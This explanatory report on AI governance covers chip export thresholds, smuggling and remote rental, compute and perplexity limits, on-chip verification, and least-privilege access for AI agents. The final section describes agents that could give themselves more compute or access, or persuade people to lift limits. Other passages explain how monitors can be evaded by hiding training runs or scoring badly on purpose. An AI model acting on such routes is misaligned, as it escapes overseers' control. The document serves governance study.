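*BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a law-firm summary, notes that the second threshold was meant to prevent workarounds such as combining many small chips. Three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each would together exceed the A100's TPP, although each is far below 4,800. If each chip had an area of 300 square millimeters, its density would be 6.7, above the limit of 5.92 that applies to data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. A manufacturer could lower the density by making the chip larger, but only silicon made with modern transistors counts toward the area, so adding a cheap piece made with older transistors would not help.

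A lower tier covered data-center chips somewhat below these limits. Exporters had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether they needed a license. One part of the tier began at a TPP of 2,400, and another began at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both thresholds. It can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Dividing that by its area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9. However, the H20 kept the H100's fast links between chips and had faster memory, neither of which counts toward TPP or density.

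| Chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Memory (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Memory speed matters when a trained model answers questions. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, the chip has to read most of the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 60 GB, an H20 can read them at most 67 times a second and an H100 at most 56 times. The H20 could therefore answer that user faster, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. It would be far slower at training, which depends more on calculation.

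The 2023 rule also covered some video game products, including Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which had a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia therefore released a version for China with 11% fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the government reversed this decision three months later. By then, the thresholds were only part of the policy, because a chip that met every published limit could suddenly lose its market, or regain it, without any change to the hardware.

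### The H200 and the rules in December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, whose TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, set out the terms. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, when a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, fall within these limits, but Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not.

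The exporter must also meet conditions that have little to do with the chip's design. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of units shipped to American customers, and the exports must not delay American orders. The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, though it may test a sample from each batch. This testing can establish a chip's TPP but can't determine what its owner will later run on it.

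US records released by a House committee list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

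Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). One reason is that China has its own controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Chinese authorities approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States is understood to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

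On November 19, 2026, the United States extended the controls to cover renting chips as well as shipping them. The table shows the main rules as of early December.

| Export of advanced AI chips | US policy |
|---|---|
| To China, below both January 2026 limits | License needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| To China, above either limit | License needed; presumption of denial |
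| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | License needed; presumption of denial |
| To any data center that provides Chinese companies with a combined TPP above 12 million | License needed; case-by-case review |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License needed, except for American companies whose suppliers file reports |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and that was never enforced. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, so the details may change.

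### Smuggling

A performance threshold works only if the restricted chips stay where they are licensed to be. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the total from press reports, online offers and other indirect evidence.

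Individual cases confirm that the trade in restricted chips is substantial. The Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States halted sales of the H20. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

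A chip is much easier to hide than a missile, and an inspector who finds a chip missing may have no idea where it is. Some American legislators want to require that chips be able to report their location. Smuggled chips cost more, though, and their owners cannot rely on the manufacturer for repairs. If smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, they supplied less than a sixth of the number the United States approved for sale in the six months to May 2026.

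### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips by renting servers abroad. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server contained eight H100-class chips, the company had access to a combined TPP of about 38 million without bringing a restricted chip into China.

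The November 2026 rule would now require a license for an arrangement of that size. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share work as one. The rule also applies to a data center that buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies.

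Compliance depends on who uses the chips, even though the threshold still looks like a hardware specification. Data center operators have to trace who owns their customers, including customers that rent through intermediaries. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model across those operators' chips, but it could run thousands of separate copies of a finished model.

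The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, because BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption reduces over-inclusion, but it requires officials to determine what chips are used for, which the thresholds were supposed to avoid. The same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so an official would need records of the software to tell the difference.

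Part of the economic burden falls on countries that the restrictions do not target. According to the South Korean outlet iNews24, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centers. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said had never happened before.

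### Chinese chips

Export controls are less effective if the buyer can make the product at home. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Huawei partly compensated for its chips' lower performance by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips could outperform an Nvidia system with 72, but would use about four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power may accept that, and a performance threshold for each chip doesn't limit how many chips the country can connect.

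In August 2026, James described Chinese manufacturers as having cornered their home market. Critics of the export controls see this as proof that the controls backfired. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. But the Chinese government had wanted domestic chips well before 2022, and its limits on H200 imports suggest that it would have protected its manufacturers even without the controls.

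### Distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, in which they train their models on the answers of stronger American ones. This requires an account with the stronger model's provider, but not the chips that trained it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be about 16 billion tokens, roughly 1/900 of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had trained V3. A fairly small amount of text can still be valuable when it shows a model how to reason through difficult problems.

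On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice in talks that July, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

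If the American official is right, chip thresholds do not close the most important route, which is distillation, and providers would have to close it by controlling accounts. Distillation weakens the controls but does not make them irrelevant, because a developer still needs chips to train a model on the copied answers and to serve it to customers.

### The dispute over whether the thresholds worked

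Supporters of the thresholds can point to their effect on the restricted companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Buyers would not pay smugglers extra for H100s if Chinese chips were as good. Supporters can therefore argue that the controls slowed Chinese AI development and made it more expensive, though they were never likely to stop it, and that repeated exceptions have weakened the controls more than the wording of the rules has.

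Critics reply that the controls also hurt people who pose no threat. In comments on the 2022 rule, one objected that only a small group of experts could understand it, so cautious companies would refuse legitimate sales. Another said it affected tens of millions of individual products, each of which someone would have to check. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign manufacturers, including Chinese ones, would take the business that American companies lost. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified the calculations in 2023.

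The evidence does not establish how much the thresholds slowed China, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited American chips. DeepSeek built its successful V3 model with chips that Nvidia had slowed down, which suggests that the 2022 threshold was weak. But DeepSeek could buy those chips only because the 2022 rule allowed their sale, so V3 does not show what the company would have achieved under the stricter 2023 rule.

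## Computing power as a stand-in for what a model can do

Export thresholds restrict who may obtain a powerful chip. Other rules apply to developers who already have chips, based on how many floating-point operations (FLOP) they use to train a model. Lawmakers care about what the finished model can do, such as help someone break into a power company's network. Nobody can test that before the model exists, so lawmakers regulate computing power, or "compute", as a proxy.

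*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for using computing power as the stand-in. Developers build models from data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can easily copy and share, while computing power comes from physical machines.

Large-scale compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in one or more data centers. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, which is more than 10,000 American homes use. Compute is also excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because engineers can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.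 A few companies also dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The proxy also leaves most computing unregulated. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centers, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A rule about large clusters of these chips would not affect someone buying a laptop.

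Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a small model trained for one dangerous task might need little compute, that better algorithms would make any threshold outdated, and that monitoring could expose private information or concentrate power. They recommended exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically.

### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks and report serious incidents, though it can try to rebut the presumption. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that this threshold comes from non-binding guidelines and applies only to models that can generate language,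 images or video.

American thresholds are higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold, as does New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

Engineers can estimate the compute for a training run with a simple formula:

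training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. To predict one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the size of a model that Meta released in 2024, the calculation is:

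6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU threshold. With the same data, a model would cross it at about 111 billion parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, which is above it. The lower figure is the better estimate of the computation used in training.

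Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they would reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 29 days |
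| 10^26 FLOP | California's and New York's laws on the largest models | 289 days |

These thresholds concern the computation that chips performed, not which chips someone has, so they are not quite hardware limits. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips knows that the owner could cross the EU threshold in a month, but not whether the owner did. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of proposals for controlling AI through its chips, Ansari (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves. Neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them.

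### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI, an American research organization, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP model in two years with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

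A newer model can outperform an older one that was trained with more computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the EU threshold and about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 of 2023, yet gpt-oss-120b is better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

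Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold each year, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as some researchers have recommended, would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

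Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Ansari describes legal loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos studied. In one, a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model to sell. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that no practical threshold could cover it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed them with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

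A training threshold also does not count the compute used when people run the model. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering instead of replying in 500, it uses 200 times as much compute and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays the same.

Distributed training makes large training runs harder to detect. Developers normally keep the chips close together because they must constantly exchange results, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately for longer. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that in one case, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. INTELLECT-1 used about a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less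 than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Distributing a run doesn't change the total computation counted under the law, but it makes that total easier to hide. A developer could rent from many cloud companies and keep each rental too small to report, much as money launderers split their deposits.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, objects that nobody knows with much confidence how risk depends on compute, and that the relationship keeps changing. Hooker therefore calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" and expects them to fail. This criticism is convincing if a threshold is meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones, but weaker if it only decides which developers must test their models, because the results can correct a wrong initial classification. The EU's rebuttable presumption is closer to the second use. Testing still misses dangerous models below the threshold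 unless a regulator has another reason to examine them.

### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead of the hardware. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as an industry-wide measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

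On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed using this measure to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may become relative to people. Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Lower perplexity means a better model, so each limit would be a perplexity score that developers may not go below. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

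Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a perplexity limit stays equally strict as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same score with half the compute, a compute threshold then permits models that would previously have needed twice as much compute. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a better measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

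On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he also explained the drawbacks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and its developer's software rewards good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic's reply raises two problems with a limit: developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and they could find better ways to train models in the meantime.

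OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in the second stage of training. California's compute threshold at least counts the operations spent on that stage.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is "far from given", particularly because developers under a limit would put more effort into the methods it still allowed.

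Perplexity is also hard for an outsider to check. A satellite can photograph a data center, but measuring perplexity requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning and a text it has not seen. A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to score badly, which is easier than scoring well. They could hand over an earlier version of the model, or choose training data that made the model good at mathematics but poor at predicting the test text. Compute thresholds were supposed to avoid the difficulty of inspecting software, and a perplexity limit would bring it back.

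### Chips that count, report or refuse

Engineers could make compute limits easier to check by building the checks into chips. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some, such as inspections and export controls, need no special chips. Ansari rated each as deployable now, achievable in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, but they help readers tell working tools from ideas that policy writers often present as equally ready.

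| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | They miss chips that developers own themselves |
| Software that recognizes training from power use and network traffic | Deployable with cooperative companies | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Location checks based on response times | Near term | They depend on a secret key staying inside the chip |
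| Metering of operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Needs research and development | It must resist attack by its owner |
| Approval of each large training run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed procedure if one government fails to answer |

Metering would replace the figures a developer reports with figures the chip records. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a protected part of the chip counts operations and signs the total with a secret key, so a verifier can tell that the figure came from that chip. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because engineers designed them for finding faults and firmware can access them.

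A correct count from each chip would still not give the total for a model. A developer could report 8,000 chips and leave out 2,000 others that worked on the same run, so the verifier also needs to know which chips were connected. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that can communicate at high speed only with a fixed group or a limited number of other chips. A few compromised chips could defeat such a limit by passing summarized results between groups that are supposed to be separate.

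*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, known as FlexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processors in a data center could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. They could also be set to block training above a limit. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would erase the secret keys and, if the designers chose, permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

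Such a processor could verify what computation took place, but not how people used the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, which looks the same on the chip whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

On-chip mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started in January 2027, they would be in place between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. On the most pessimistic dates, the mechanisms would be in place about three years after that period ended.

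### Location checks

Checking a chip's location is simpler because no software can make a signal travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 30 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

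Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But if a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, a small computer in Singapore could answer the servers while the chip was in Beijing. The check also shows only where a chip is, so it would not reveal a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia. An unanswered message could mean that someone had smuggled the chip or just unplugged it.

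In May 2025, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in both houses of Congress. It would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with location verification within 180 days of enactment, and to report signs of diversion or tampering. Exporters could use software, firmware or hardware, but the short deadline makes software the most likely choice because designing a new chip takes years.

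Proposals to track the location of chips have already met political resistance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" or kill switches and should not have any. Reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than letting a foreign government turn it off, but a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware may not trust that the chip has no kill switch.

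### How far firmware brings the update problem back

Some on-chip mechanisms would not require new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that changes to firmware or drivers, the programs that operate a device, may be enough. Manufacturers could then add the mechanisms to chips already in use, but another update could remove them, just as an update accidentally removed Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

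Signed firmware makes it harder for an owner to change a chip's firmware. When an H100 starts, it checks its firmware's signature using keys fixed in the chip during manufacture. To run a different version, an owner would need to find a flaw in this check or obtain the manufacturer's signing key. But the H100's protections were meant for customers who share a cloud computer, and they do not protect against physical attacks by the chip's owner.

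A designer could instead build the rule into the circuit. Ansari describes an off-switch design by James Petrie in which 10,000 small blocks on a chip each need a signed license to keep working. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would make up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The blocks and the regulator's public key are hardwired, so no update can replace the key or repair a flaw in the blocks.

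FlexHEG falls between these two approaches. Its rules are in firmware, but a new version might need signatures from several governments before the guarantee processor accepts it. This would prevent the chip's owner from quietly removing a limit by installing new software after an inspection. However, whoever holds the signing keys could loosen the rules for everyone, or tighten them in a way that one country had never agreed to.

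To keep every chip current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block any chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. An owner who found a flaw could then exploit it until the next update was due. In 90 days, 10,000 chips can perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. A shorter interval would reduce the computing an owner could do in that time, but it would give the governments that sign updates a faster way to shut down another country's data centers.

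An enclosure may not need to stop every attack, and none will. Ansari argues that a state with a specialized laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and the work would leave traces inspectors could find. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture is the more serious threat, because every chip in the production run would have it. Physical protection therefore reduces and slows the update problem but does not eliminate it.

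### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific results.

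Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Monitoring chips, power and network traffic would help each side detect secret runs. But each side could also use the data to learn how often the other's laboratories run experiments, how reliable their chips are and how quickly the country could mobilize its data centers in a crisis. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman described. With AI, each government also has to consider what a rival's future systems might infer from data it hands over today.

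Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears such inferences provides less data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the original fear of spying. Better tools for analyzing the data can therefore reduce the chance of an agreement, even though they make cheating easier to detect.

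Daley argues that this can happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Chips that report only a total could weaken the loop by giving a rival the answer without the underlying data. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants governments to test for it, but considers it unproven against a hostile state. Even a well-designed chip cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining its reports with satellite images and data on company hiring and power use.

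The agreement would also have to provide evidence quickly. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, so monthly reports could arrive after the developer had finished the model and copied it. Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, because a large run produces evidence before the model is complete. But Daley treats it as a warning sign rather than a lasting measure of what models can do, and expects that governments will have to replace it as the technology changes.

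### A draft treaty with strict limits

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The 70-billion-parameter model used as an example, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would be illegal to train again. People could keep using existing models.

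The draft also limits hardware directly. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, though they could pass 10^22 in 18 days. Ten groups with 16 chips each, cooperating over the internet, could reach 10^24 in about six months if slow connections didn't delay them. The limit therefore makes a secret violation slow for one small group, but not for a network of them.

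Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, because the on-chip tools do not yet exist. This would give them strong evidence, but it is also the type of access most likely to start Daley's feedback loop. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead and would create some risk of authoritarian control. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race to superintelligence, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

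Even these limits alone would not hold back capability for long. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. A new algorithm needs no data center and may fit on a few pages, so inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on as well as how they were using their chips.

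## Network access, credentials and tools for software agents

What a software agent can affect depends on the files it can open, the networks it can reach, the passwords it holds and the payments it can make. It has no motor or weapon to inspect, but whoever runs it usually controls all of this access and can withhold any part of it without understanding how the model works.

### Least privilege

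The main rule for limiting an AI agent's access is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The rule is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists it among eight design principles for preventing unauthorized access to information. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because if only three programs can delete a file, an auditor needs to check only those three.

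Other principles on the list also apply to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in unnoticed. They also wanted systems to check every access instead of relying on the result of an earlier check, and to require two separate keys where feasible, as bank safe-deposit boxes do.

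Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can list what it needs. A user may ask an agent to book a train in the morning and repair a website in the afternoon, and each task requires different privileges. Giving the agent permanent access to everything it might need is more convenient, but it violates the principle.

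### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues' plan for preventing loss of control builds on least privilege rather than on a system's capabilities and propensities, because experts disagree about which of those are dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether an AI system would need to be able to copy itself to spread beyond human control. Some capabilities may also be dangerous only in combination, which a separate threshold for each would miss.

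The framework from Stix and colleagues starts with the deployment context, meaning the task and its setting. A system that transcribes archived documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps the same army choose targets. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and could spread before people could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

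The next step is to limit the agent's affordances, meaning the actions available to it. For each one, the operator asks whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. For instance, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or wider access. If the task requires the affordance, the operator restricts it with permissions, which may let the agent read a mailbox but not delete anything. Permission to run any code on a machine needs particular care, because the agent can then act without its user knowing.

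Stix and colleagues say the framework needs no complex or costly technology. That is true of deciding not to deploy a system, but enforcing narrow permissions takes considerable engineering. They expect the framework to weaken over time, because its limits make systems less useful and advanced systems might persuade people to lift the limits. Commercial pressure is already visible in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which describes how its Claude models are routinely given access that could take down an internal service. The company would have refused to grant that access a year earlier. Anthropic says safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows with access. If failures became ten times rarer and the worst one ten times more damaging, the expected loss could stay the same while the worst case became much harder to survive.

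### A register of risks

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* introduced the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in December 2025 for organizations that have to approve many agents. The framework's developers work at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, and a Singapore university. They group many of the risks by the actions an agent can carry out on its own, such as running code or making payments. They chose actions over tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things, so a separate rule for every tool would soon be out of date.

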